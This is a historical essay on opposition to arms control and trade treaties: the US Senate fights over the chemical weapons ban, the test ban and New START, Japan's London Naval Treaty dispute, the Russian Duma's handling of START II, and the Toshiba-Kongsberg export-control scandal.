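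In 1997 the administration mounted a full campaign for the treaty. Retired chairmen of the Joint Chiefs endorsed it, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association lobbied undecided senators. Opponents could not easily portray either group as dupes of Iran. A poll commissioned by supporters found strong backing even among conservatives, and some Republicans said they worried that voters would think their party was "in favor of poison gas."

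Jesse Helms, who now chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, used his control of the treaty to bargain. He won a reorganisation of the State Department and most of the conditions he wanted in the Senate's resolution, which eventually contained 28. One addressed Article X by allowing the United States to give hostile governments only medical antidotes and treatment. Helms wanted five more, including requirements that Clinton renegotiate Article X and that Russia and the rogue states ratify first. Waiting for the rogue states would in effect have let Iraq or North Korea decide whether the United States could join. The Senate struck out all five.

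On 23 April, the day before the vote, Dole announced that the conditions had met his concerns. Lott then backed the treaty after Clinton promised in writing to withdraw from it if other countries used its provisions on exchange and trade to spread chemical weapons. Conservatives were furious with Lott, and he remembered their anger when the test ban came up two years later.

Both sides were partly right. Members destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, and the United States finished its share in July 2023. Libya joined in 2004 and Iraq in 2009. But Syria, which joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, kept some of its chemical weapons and used sarin again in 2017. Britain blamed Russia for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, a year after Moscow said it had destroyed its last stocks. North Korea has not joined. There is little evidence that Article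 X helped any of these programmes, so the charge that members would cheat has proved much more accurate than the charge that the treaty would arm them.

### Jon Kyl's count

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) would have extended Kennedy's 1963 test ban to underground nuclear explosions. Clinton was the first leader to sign it, in September 1996. The United States had not tested since 1992, so the treaty would have turned a voluntary halt into a permanent obligation. It also provided for 321 monitoring stations around the world and on-site inspections. Helms kept it in his committee for two years, demanding that Clinton first submit two unrelated agreements, one on missile defence and one on climate change.

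According to the Washington Examiner's *The Right Thing for Our Country*, an admiring account written just after the vote, Kyl began organising in the spring of 1999 after hearing that the administration was planning an international conference on the treaty. He expected it to start a campaign for ratification. With Paul Coverdell of Georgia, he quietly canvassed Republican senators and found about 30 opponents by June and 34, enough to block the treaty, by September. Lott and Helms wanted at least 40, because they had seen opposition to the chemical weapons treaty weaken. Kyl and Coverdell handed out briefing books and brought in former weapons scientists, and by the end of September they had 44.

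Their best recruit was Schlesinger, a defence secretary under Nixon and Ford who had also run the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA and the Energy Department. He spoke to Republican senators over lunch on 21 September, then spent half an hour alone with Susan Collins of Maine, a wavering moderate. Lott said later that Schlesinger had influenced him more than anyone.

The Democrats did not know about the count. In July all 45 of them had signed a letter demanding hearings, and in September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to sit on the Senate floor "like a potted plant" and obstruct other business. Lott then offered them a vote within days. They wanted more time but had demanded action too publicly to refuse, and on 1 October they accepted 14 hours of general debate and one amendment for each party. The CTBT had three days of hearings. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects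 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* compares this with the INF Treaty, which had 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the floor.

On 7 October, the last day of hearings, the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories testified to the Armed Services Committee. Their job was to keep the warheads working without test explosions through "stockpile stewardship", a programme of computer simulation and laboratory experiments costing $4.5 billion a year. They said the country was entering "uncharted waters" and that they could not guarantee success. When Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, pressed them, they said they supported the treaty if Congress paid for the programme and adopted six safeguards. The next day they said in a statement that they were confident. A colleague recalled in the Congressional Record that Robert Byrd, the Senate's senior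 Democrat, had noticed they were "uneasy". Byrd voted "present" on the treaty instead of yes.

Clinton's six safeguards derived from the four that the Joint Chiefs obtained in 1963, but they reassured sceptics less. In 1963 the government could promise an aggressive programme of underground tests. The treaty at issue in 1999 ruled out all tests, so the closest Clinton could come was a promise to consider withdrawing if the laboratories lost confidence in an important warhead.

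The administration had endorsers too, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Hugh Shelton, four of his predecessors and 32 winners of the Nobel Prize in physics. But some of them worked for the president. Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania, one of the four Republicans who voted for the treaty, told the Senate that he had asked Shelton whether serving Clinton affected his opinion, and that Shelton had replied that he would rather retire than state views he did not hold, according to the Congressional Record. Kyl produced a letter against the treaty from six former defence secretaries, and Helms read out what Clinton's defence secretary, William Cohen, had said against a test ban when he was a Republican senator.

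On the day the laboratory directors testified, Richard Lugar of Indiana announced that he would vote against the test ban treaty. Lugar had done more than any other Republican to get the chemical weapons treaty approved, and a Republican colleague called his decision "fatal". From then on the Democrats tried only to postpone the vote. Sixty-two senators, 24 of them Republicans, signed a letter favoring a delay. Lott wanted Clinton to promise not to raise the treaty again during his presidency, but Clinton refused. Changing the schedule also required every senator's agreement, so a few conservatives could block any compromise. On a procedural vote that could have set the treaty aside, every Republican sided with Lott.

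### Warheads or rivals

This debate included two kinds of argument. The first, which did not depend on any other country violating the treaty, was that American warheads would become less reliable. Kyl pointed out that some materials in the warheads decay, that designers had expected the warheads to last about 20 years, and that about a third of the designs deployed since 1958 had needed tests to fix problems found later. He added that only one of the nine types still in service had every available safety feature, and that adding the missing features to the other types might require tests.

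The second kind of argument was about rivals. Kyl told the Senate that monitors could not confidently identify explosions below one kiloton, and that decoupling could make a 1,000-ton test look like a 14-ton one. He said Russia and China had poor records of keeping agreements, and cited newspaper reports that American intelligence suspected both of recent tests. Lugar worried that the treaty did not define a nuclear explosion, since Russia thought it permitted some very small explosions that the United States considered forbidden. He also objected that an inspection would need approval from 30 of the executive council's 51 members, whereas under the chemical weapons treaty an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it.

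Paul Robinson, who directed the Sandia laboratory, connected the two arguments when he testified that the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it obeyed a total ban while others tested just below the level that monitors could detect. Harry Reid of Nevada, who supported the treaty, conceded in the Congressional Record that very small tests might escape notice, and that a country could drop a device in the ocean and leave before it exploded. He still thought the treaty was worth having, because nobody could build a modern arsenal with such tests.

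In the spring of 1999 a congressional inquiry, the Cox report, accused Beijing of stealing American warhead designs. In *Remarks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton (1999) made his case for the CTBT and was also asked about the inquiry into Chinese espionage. Opponents could have argued that China now had the designs and would use a ban to catch up, but neither Kyl nor Lugar did. Kyl mentioned espionage only briefly, as a danger of storing weapons data on computers, and Lugar's statement did not mention China.

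The reliability argument persuaded more senators. Kyl put it first and gave it the most time, and Lugar also began with it. The six former defence secretaries called declining confidence in the stockpile the "one dominant, inescapable result" of ratification. A Republican policy statement, reproduced by the State Department's International Information Programs, also rested mainly on the condition of the weapons. The charge about Russia may have counted for more in private, however. John Warner of Virginia, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said in the Congressional Record's *Remarks by Senators on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) that much of what had convinced him was classified. His committee's closed hearing covered Russia's stockpile as well as American warheads.

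Republicans' later statements support a third explanation. According to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999), opponents of the treaty still favoured the voluntary halt to American testing. If warheads urgently needed tests, or if Russia and China were gaining by cheating, the halt was as dangerous as the treaty and lacked its inspections. The objection consistent with supporting the halt was that the treaty was permanent, whereas a president could end a voluntary halt at any time. Many Republicans also did not want to give Clinton a victory eight months after the Senate had acquitted him in his impeachment trial.

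There was also evidence against the claim that the treaty favoured America's rivals. The Arms Control Association's *Russia, China, U.S. Allies Condemn Senate Defeat of Treaty* reported that the weapons establishments in Moscow and Beijing had long opposed the ban, presumably because they depended more on test explosions than American laboratories did. The Chinese foreign ministry had nevertheless urged the Senate to ratify. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) published an article ridiculing The New York Times for citing this appeal as a sign of America's lost moral leadership. The appeal did little to help the treaty, just as Bulganin's letter had done little to help Stevenson.

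### The test ban in 2026

The warnings about American warheads have not come true so far. The government has certified the stockpile every year without a test explosion. Schlesinger had told the Senate that one laboratory expected the plutonium cores of some warheads to last 35 years, but a review in 2006 put the minimum lifetime for most types at about a century. Kyl had questioned whether the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser built for the stewardship programme, would ever ignite a fusion reaction. It did so in December 2022, more than a decade behind schedule.

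The doubts about verification have held up better. The monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's tests, including the first, which was under a kiloton, but smaller or muffled explosions are still hard to detect. On 6 February 2026 a State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a secret test in June 2020 and hiding it by decoupling, which muffles the seismic signal. China denied this, and the head of the monitoring organisation said its stations had not detected an event consistent with a nuclear test. That does not settle the matter, since China was accused of hiding the test from such stations. Nobody can demand an inspection, because the treaty is not in force.

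The CTBT takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and the United States is one of several that have not. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the testing of nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said the planned work would involve no nuclear explosions. As of early 2026 the United States had not carried out a nuclear test explosion since September 1992.

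### New START and its price

The Moscow Treaty, which George W. Bush signed in 2002, required the United States and Russia to reduce their deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 within ten years and contained no verification measures of its own. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it flimsy, but Democrats preferred it to nothing and the Senate approved it 95 to 0. Its replacement, New START, which Barack Obama signed in April 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 and added inspections and data exchanges. Kreps and colleagues argue that, on its terms alone, New START should have passed as easily as the Moscow Treaty.

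In their view, the difference was mostly the president. Obama had called for a world without nuclear weapons, and Jeff Sessions of Alabama told reporters that people with that aim would not negotiate hard enough. A former Obama adviser told Kreps and colleagues that Bush could have told legislators "trust us", but they did not trust Obama to have got the best deal. Circumstances had also changed, as Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008 and Republicans had a midterm election to win.

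Critics said the treaty gave Russia "everything", as Kyl put it. It left out short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had about ten times as many. It also capped deployed missiles and bombers at 700, which would force cuts on the United States but not on Russia, which was retiring old missiles faster than it could replace them. Data exchanged in February 2011 confirmed that Russia was already below the limits, with 1,537 warheads on 521 missiles and bombers, while the United States was above them, with 1,800 on 882. Supporters replied that the limits would restrain the forces Russia was about to build. By September 2022 Russia had risen to 1,549 warheads, one below the limit of 1,550, which suggests that the limit mattered.

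The other main charge was that New START would limit American missile defence. Its preamble acknowledged a link between offensive and defensive weapons, and one article barred both sides from converting missile silos to hold interceptors. Moscow also said it might withdraw if American defences grew too much. John McCain of Arizona proposed deleting the preamble's reference to the link, which would have reopened the negotiations. The Senate rejected his amendment 59 to 37. Obama wrote to senators that the treaty would not constrain missile defence and that work on a system in Europe was going ahead. The United States later opened an interceptor base in Romania and added interceptors in Alaska without breaking the treaty.

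Other Republican senators again followed Kyl's lead, and this time the White House knew it. Officials had at least thirty exchanges with him between August 2009 and November 2010. In return for his support, he wanted money to modernise nuclear weapons and the laboratories and factories that maintain them. Sam Nunn had made a similar demand of Carter over SALT II. When Obama submitted the treaty in May 2010, he promised $80 billion over ten years, and after the Republicans gained seats in the November elections he raised the figure to about $85 billion. Kyl still withdrew his support that month.

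Obama kept the offer open, and Bob Corker of Tennessee, who like Kyl was more conservative than the senators the treaty needed, accepted the package that Kyl had turned down. General James Cartwright, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, spoke publicly for the treaty. So did a secretary of state from each of the last five Republican administrations, including Henry Kissinger, who had written against the CTBT on the day the Senate rejected it. Republicans who wanted to vote yes could cite a general, their party's elder statesmen and a larger weapons budget, and on 22 December thirteen Republicans voted for the treaty. It still drew more votes against it than any earlier ratified arms treaty between Washington and Moscow.

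### The end of New START

New START was to last ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. In 2020 the first Trump administration made China's participation a condition of extending it. Beijing refused to take part, pointing out that its arsenal was far smaller, and American officials put Chinese flags on empty seats at talks in Vienna. Joe Biden extended the treaty in February 2021, without needing a Senate vote, two days before it would have expired.

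Russia then strengthened the case against New START. It refused to resume the inspections that both sides had stopped during the pandemic, and in February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits. American officials could no longer check this through inspections or data exchanges, although satellites could still count silos and submarines.

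In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the limits for another year after the treaty ended. Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea. By January 2026 he was telling reporters, "If it expires, it expires," and that he wanted a better agreement that included China. On 4 February his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said real arms control was impossible without China because China's stockpile was growing so fast. New START lapsed the next day, and Trump called it badly negotiated and said Russia was violating it.

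The argument about China, the same overtaking charge that had helped to end the INF Treaty, was stronger than it had been in 2010. The Pentagon put China's stockpile at a little over 600 warheads and expected more than 1,000 by 2030, and American planners feared having to deter Russia and China at once with a force sized for Russia alone. But letting the limits lapse did not restrain China, and it freed Russia, which had more warheads in reserve than China had in total. One more year at the old ceiling would have done the United States little harm, because loading reserve warheads onto missiles takes time and a president could have prepared for it while the limits stood.

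The Senate did not vote on any of this, because Putin's offer asked only for a matching promise, which Trump could have made on his own authority. Critics therefore had to persuade only Trump, rather than the 34 senators needed to block a treaty. The weapons programmes that Obama had promised in return for ratification continued after the treaty expired. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said later in February that his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, but neither side has inspectors to check.

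## Opposition in Japan and Russia: the London Naval Treaty and START II

American critics of an arms treaty need only 34 senators to defeat it. Critics in Japan in 1930 and in Russia in the 1990s worked under different rules, but they made much the same charge, that their government was giving up weapons it needed on terms that favoured the United States. Both governments eventually won approval for their treaties, but both treaties soon collapsed.

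### Japan and the 70 percent ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 10:10:6. Many Japanese officers thought Japan's share was too low. Their navy had aimed for 70 percent of American strength since a 1907 defence plan, according to a Japan Society book review. Its planners assumed that an American fleet would need to be about one and a half times as strong as Japan's to win after crossing the Pacific. If Japan had 70 percent of American strength, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong, just below that threshold. At 60 percent it would be 1.67 times as strong, which was above the threshold, so this reasoning left little room for compromise.

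The naval powers met in London in January 1930 to limit smaller warships. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi's cabinet asked for 70 percent of the American total in these ships and 70 percent in heavy cruisers, the most powerful of them. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* records that Japan got roughly the total it wanted but conceded on heavy cruisers. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the heavy cruiser limits as 180,000 tons for the United States and 108,400 for Japan, or 60 percent. But the United States also agreed to finish only 15 of its 18 heavy cruisers by 1935, so until then Japan would have about 72 percent of the American tonnage.

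The charge that the terms favoured the Americans was therefore correct about the ceiling but not about the next five years. Some American officers thought the terms favoured Japan. The president of the Naval War College told a Senate committee that the treaty lessened the chances of a successful American campaign, according to the Waikato Times' *The Naval Pact* (1930). Each navy judged the treaty by its own chances of winning a war in the western Pacific, so no ratio could satisfy both.

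### The right of supreme command

Japan's Navy Ministry, which handled budgets and administration, mostly accepted naval limits, while the Naval General Staff, which planned for war, mostly rejected them. Historians call the two sides the treaty faction and the fleet faction. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) traces their dispute through the navy's own records. Admiral Kato Kanji, chief of the General Staff, led the fleet faction. Its most famous supporter was Togo Heihachiro, whose destruction of the Russian fleet in 1905 would have made him the ideal person to endorse a treaty.

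In March 1930, according to a telegram from William Castle, the acting American ambassador, Kato told Hamaguchi that 70 percent was "the minimum compatible with national security." The Japanese delegates in London were more flexible, and the British knew it. Aberystwyth University reproduces two telegrams that British codebreakers intercepted. In one, naval officials in Tokyo demanded firmness. In the other, sent near the end of the conference, the delegates indicated that they would accept a compromise. Negotiators often cite hard-liners at home as a reason to refuse a concession, but this tactic is much less effective when the other side is reading their messages.

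Hamaguchi was running the Navy Ministry while the minister was in London. On 1 April his cabinet accepted the compromise despite Kato's objections, and the delegates signed the treaty three weeks later.

Opponents then found a more powerful argument than tonnage in the constitution, which gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy. The chiefs of staff advised him on command without going through the cabinet. A separate article gave him the power to decide the size of the forces. The government held that the cabinet advised him on size because it was a matter of money and diplomacy. Kato's supporters replied that the size of the fleet determined what war plans were possible, so a cabinet that settled the size without the General Staff's consent had usurped the emperor's right of supreme command.

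The constitution's wording did not settle the question, so the claim was arguable. It also worked as a particularly damaging charge of disloyalty, because it cast the cabinet as opposing the emperor and required no proof that the Americans had bribed anyone. The government could not rebut it with cruiser figures, since the offence would have been the same if the treaty had given Japan 80 percent.

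The main opposition party, the Seiyukai, took up the accusation in parliament. The accusation implied that no cabinet could overrule the navy, which was a short-sighted position for a party that hoped to govern.

Hamaguchi still won. His party had gained a large majority in the February election, and Saionji Kinmochi, the last of the elder statesmen who advised the emperor, supported him. Time reported that a crowd of 15,000 cheered the chief delegate when he landed at Kobe. Kato showed his disapproval by refusing to attend a farewell dinner for Castle, and he lost his post in June. To quiet the navy, the government gave it roughly three-quarters of the about 500 million yen it wanted for building that the treaty still allowed. The Privy Council, a body of senior advisers that had to examine treaties, gave way under cabinet pressure, and Japan ratified on 2 October 1930.

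In May the Taranaki Daily News' *Japan and Naval Pact* (1930) had called the cabinet's independence from the naval staff the most important step yet in breaking the armed forces' political domination. Kawada (2004), in *Hamaguchi Osachi and the London Naval Treaty of 1930*, agrees that government by political parties was working by then. Kawada also argues that Hamaguchi and Kato disagreed about how Japan should deal with the United States and China, as well as about budgets and ships. This helps to explain why extra money for the navy did not end the quarrel.

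### How Japan left the naval limits

On 14 November 1930 a young ultranationalist, Sagoya Tomeo, shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station. Sagoya reportedly said that the prime minister had violated the supreme command but could not explain what that meant. Hamaguchi resigned the following April and died in August 1931.

In September 1931 army officers began the conquest of Manchuria without the cabinet's approval. In May 1932 young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, who had led the Seiyukai when it accused Hamaguchi of usurping the supreme command. Courts gave the officers light sentences.

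The treaty faction then lost control of the navy. In 1933 and 1934 a new minister forced several of its leading admirals to retire, and the General Staff gained more say over the size of the fleet. The London limits ran only until the end of 1936, so supporters had to win the argument again, when most of the people who had won it in 1930 were dead or out of office. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It walked out of a new naval conference in January 1936, after the other powers refused to grant it equality, and by the end of the year it was free of all limits.

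The treaty fight of 1930 left the military with a lasting grievance against party government, but it did not cause all of this. The Depression ruined many farming families, whose sons served in the armed forces, and the conquest of Manchuria would have strained relations with Washington under any naval ratio.

Later events also undercut Kato's military argument, because the treaties that the fleet faction resented had been restraining the United States, which had larger shipyards. In 1940 Congress voted to expand the American navy by about 70 percent. By 1941 Japan's fleet had reached roughly the 70 percent of American strength that Kato had wanted, but Japanese planners expected the ratio to fall to about 30 percent by 1944.

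### START II and the Russian parliament

Russia, too, was the poorer party to its treaty, the second Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START II), which Boris Yeltsin and George H. W. Bush signed on 3 January 1993. Yeltsin called it "the treaty of hope," according to *Rise and Fall of START II* (Pikayev, 1999). It would cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 long-range warheads, about half of what START I, signed in 1991, allowed, and ban land-based missiles with more than one warhead, the weapons that American critics of SALT II had feared most. The United States Senate approved it 87 to 4 in January 1996.

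Opponents in the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, said that START II favoured the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* (2000), they argued that multiple-warhead land missiles were the core of the Russian force, while the United States kept most of its warheads on submarines, where the treaty still allowed several per missile. They also argued that Russia would have to build hundreds of single-warhead missiles just to reach the new warhead limit. Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the Duma's defence committee, estimated that Russia would need 500 to 700 of them, at a cost of $40 billion to $50 billion.

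The rules for removing warheads also favored the United States. A country could keep a land missile by removing up to four warheads, as long as only one was left. Most American land missiles carried three, so the United States could keep them. Most of the Russian ones carried ten, so Russia would have to destroy them. If the treaty later broke down, the United States could put perhaps 2,000 stored warheads back on its missiles, but Russia would already have destroyed the missiles it needed to do the same.

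Many supporters of ratification agreed that the terms favoured the United States, but argued that Russia's force would shrink whatever the Duma did, because its missiles were wearing out and it could not afford to replace them. Only a treaty, they said, would make the American force shrink as well. Dmitry Rogozin, who chaired the international affairs committee, called START II "a treaty about American disarmament," as Lambroschini reported in *Russia* (2000).

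Alexei Arbatov, a deputy from the liberal party Yabloko, gave an American audience the figures the government had shown the Duma, and Yabloko published the talk. The last column of the table compares the weapons each country could still fire after the other struck first.

| Ceiling | Cost to Russia of staying at it for ten years | Share of Russian defence budget | American lead in surviving weapons |
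|---|---|---|---|
| START I, 6,000 to 7,000 warheads | $33 billion | 65 percent | 15 to 1, if Russia could not pay |
| START II, about 3,000 | $26 billion | 50 percent | 3 to 1 |
| START III (proposed), about 2,000 | $14 billion | 27 percent | About even |

The Russian government needed votes for START II, so it had reason to make the alternative look grim. Arbatov thought that Russia could have afforded to stay at the START I level by raising defence spending from 2.8 to 3.5 percent of national income and cutting its army by about a third, though almost nobody wanted to do this. By the government's own figures, START II still left the United States three times as strong. The case for it therefore depended on a third treaty, and critics warned that the United States would have little reason to negotiate one once it had START II.

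### Seven years of delay

Yeltsin submitted START II to the Duma in 1995, but the Communists and their allies dominated the chamber after that year's election, and many deputies opposed anything he wanted. NATO's plan to admit Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic strengthened opposition to the treaty. Deputies argued that the alliance might station nuclear weapons near Russia's borders, and that a country with a decaying army should not give up its best missiles.

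In 1997 the two governments tried to meet the objections by moving the deadline for destroying missiles from 2003 to 2007, by which time most of the Russian ones would be due for retirement anyway, and by agreeing to aim for a lower ceiling in START III. The concessions drew little interest. The organisers of a General Staff briefing on the treaty in June 1998 expected more than 150 deputies, but fewer than 50 came.

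Under Yeltsin, the Duma came closest to ratifying START II in autumn 1998, when some Communists had joined the government of Prime Minister Yevgeny Primakov. In December, Pikayev wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that Yeltsin might finally win ratification because of the Communists, his main rivals. Days later the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and the Duma postponed its vote. It then scheduled a debate for 2 April 1999, but NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo on 24 March, and the Duma cancelled the debate.

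Critics of START II argued that Russia needed its missiles because the United States would use force against weaker countries whenever it chose, and the Kosovo bombing looked to many Russians like proof. The bombing did not change the warhead count under the treaty, just as the invasion of Afghanistan had not changed the terms of SALT II.

### Putin's vote and the end of START II

The Communists lost seats in the December 1999 election, and Yeltsin resigned on the last day of the year. Vladimir Putin, a former KGB officer who was fighting a popular war in Chechnya, won the presidency in March 2000 and made ratification a priority. Igor Sergeyev, the defence minister, who had commanded the missile forces that the treaty would cut, also supported ratification.

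On 14 April the Duma approved START II by 288 votes to 131, with 226 needed. Gennady Zyuganov, the Communist leader, called it "another defeat of Russia" and blamed traitors, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Duma Approves START II, Implications Unclear*. The accusation had little effect because Putin, like Richard Nixon in 1972, was hard to picture as a dupe of the other side.

Arbatov gave a blunter explanation. He counted 123 deputies who would have voted for the treaty in any case and 121 who would have voted against it. The other 155 belonged to parties that followed the Kremlin, and he was sure that 70 percent of them would have voted no if left to themselves. On those figures, about 170 deputies would have voted for the treaty in a free vote, well short of the number required.

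The Duma attached conditions to ratification, which Disarmament Diplomacy's *Russian Ratification of START II* (2000) reproduces. The government had to finance the nuclear forces adequately, a familiar kind of side payment. Russia could withdraw if the United States left the ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, or if anyone placed nuclear weapons in the new NATO countries. START II would not take effect until the United States had ratified several agreements of 1997, including some that clarified the ABM Treaty.

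That last condition kept START II from taking effect. Jesse Helms, who still chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, thought the ABM Treaty constrained American defences too much. *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved* (Bleek, 2000) reported that Bill Clinton had held the agreements back largely because Helms had indicated that the Senate would reject them. Clinton never submitted them. George W. Bush then withdrew from the ABM Treaty to build defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

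Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, called the announcement "more symbolic than substantive" because the treaty had never been in force. In 2000 Putin had threatened to leave the whole system of arms control treaties if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty. Instead, three weeks before the American withdrawal took effect, he signed the Moscow Treaty, which set a lower ceiling on warheads than START II and allowed land-based missiles to carry more than one. RFE/RL reported that Zyuganov called the Moscow Treaty "national treason," but his party and its allies held only about 100 of the Duma's 450 seats.

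### Whether the Russian critics were right

The critics were right that the terms of START II were unequal and right to doubt that START III would follow. Later events also supported them on the harder question of what Russia would do without the treaty. Zyuganov had said in 2000 that the heavy missiles could protect the country for another 15 years, and some were still on duty in the 2020s. Around 2010, Russia also began deploying a multiple-warhead version of its newest land-based missile, as opponents of the treaty had proposed.

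The United States cut its deployed force below the START II ceiling, although the treaty's supporters had feared that it would keep 6,000 warheads or more while Russia's force shrank. By 2014 it had also reduced every one of its land missiles to a single warhead. Russia thus avoided the treaty's main burden and still got much of the American reduction.

The critics could not have known this in 2000. Rising oil prices paid for Russia's new missiles, and another president might not have made the American cuts. The danger they saw in stored American warheads also remains. Now that New START has expired, the US Air Force says it can put multiple warheads back on its land missiles if ordered to, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators in February 2026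 that Russia could load warheads faster than the United States, the Arms Control Association reported. START II would have banned the multiple-warhead land missiles that give Russia part of that advantage.

### Obedient legislatures and independent armed forces

The Duma held up START II for years under a weak president and approved it within weeks of a strong president's election, though the arguments about relative gains had hardly changed. Arbatov expected 70 to 80 percent of deputies to support Putin just as readily if he retaliated against an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Washington could learn from the vote what Putin wanted in April 2000, but very little about whether Russia would keep to the treaty if he changed his mind.

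Japan's navy was a greater obstacle to the treaty than its parliament, where the balance of seats in 1930 made the naval limits look safe. In the United States, the Joint Chiefs of Staff have bargained hard over treaties, but they answer to the president and usually testify in favour once they have accepted a deal. Kato's General Staff answered to the emperor, so the navy could take the extra money, keep opposing the treaty, and wait for a weaker cabinet.

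## Export controls, from machine tools to AI chips

In disputes over export controls, companies that want to sell to a rival face the charge of helping it. They sometimes reply that their goods help the rival little or, more boldly, that the ban helps it more than the sale would, because the rival will buy elsewhere or learn to make the goods itself. Exporters made both arguments about machine tools in 1987, satellites after 1999 and AI chips from 2022.

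### CoCom before the scandal

In January 1950 the United States and its allies began coordinating their embargoes on the Soviet bloc through the Paris-based Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes how little power CoCom had. It was not based on a treaty, and its permanent staff numbered about a dozen. Its members kept secret lists of goods they would not sell, and a government needed the consent of all the others to make an exception. Each government enforced the lists on its own exporters and faced no penalty for failing to.

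A CoCom member that quietly broke the rules could do better than one that followed them. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then agreed after learning that the Soviets could get such presses from France, but CoCom turned the request down because the French would not admit to having sold any.

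American exporters complained of losing business in this way throughout the Reagan years. Hirsch (1987) reports in *Export Control Policy* that Caterpillar, which makes heavy machinery, held 85 percent of its Soviet market in 1978 but only about 15 percent six years later, and that most of the lost sales went to the Japanese firm Komatsu. Exporters blamed Reagan's 1982 embargo on equipment for a Siberian gas pipeline, although the 85 percent figure dates from four years before the embargo. In February 1987 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that the United States had lost $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs to all its export controls in 1985 alone. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official most identified with strict controls, called the panel's conclusion about losses "complete rubbish."

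The panel still had influence, partly because officials could argue for looser rules without sounding soft on security. Paul Freedenberg of the Commerce Department told Congress in March that security depended on healthy technology companies and that the government should not "bite the hand that feeds us." Hirsch observes that the dispute did not divide liberals from conservatives. Conservatives had to choose between the Pentagon and industry, and industry was winning for a few months in 1987.

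### Toshiba's milling machines

News of an illegal sale then reached the public. In the autumn of 1979 a Soviet trade agency had sought machines to cut ship propellers and found Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company 50.8 percent owned by the electronics group Toshiba. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four milling machines for about $17 million, and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, agreed to supply the computers that controlled them. Each machine stood two storeys high and could shape large curved blades very precisely because it controlled nine axes of movement at once, whereas CoCom allowed only two.

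According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine falsely told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model for an electric power project in Leningrad, and Kongsberg gave Norwegian officials a matching story. Toshiba Machine later also sold four five-axis machines disguised as drilling equipment. Neither country's customs officers could tell the difference. The sales came to light because Hitori Kumagai, who had represented a Japanese trading firm in Moscow, lost his job, reportedly demanded money to keep quiet, and wrote to CoCom in December 1985.

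When the case became public in 1987, members of Congress turned on two allies. John Heinz, a Pennsylvania Republican, said the companies had ransomed American security for $17 million. Jesse Helms spoke of treason against the free world, and several members invited the press to watch them smash a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer. In late June the Senate voted to bar all of Toshiba's imports for two to five years, by 92 to 5 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* and by 95 to 2 according to Hirsch. It voted 78 to 19 against making the ban permanent. *Is Tokyo Fulfilling Lenin's Prediction?* (Conboy 1987), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, alluded to the saying, usually attributed to Lenin, that capitalists would sell the rope for their own hanging.

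CoCom had seen many violations, but this one caused a storm. Wicken (1988), in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a Norwegian study of the affair, traces much of the reaction to the Pentagon office that policed technology exports. Its officials were losing the argument with industry, and they publicised the case to show what happened when allies controlled their own technology loosely. They won support from two groups that seldom worked together, protectionists who wanted to keep Japanese goods out and export promoters who hoped to use the scandal to open Japan's market. Congress was also angry about the trade deficit with Japan and about allies who, in its view, paid too little for their own defence.

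According to Wicken, Kongsberg's staff broke the rules so readily because their computer division was close to bankruptcy and many European engineers saw CoCom's lists as a way of protecting American industry. Norwegian police eventually found more than 100 illegal Kongsberg exports to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987.

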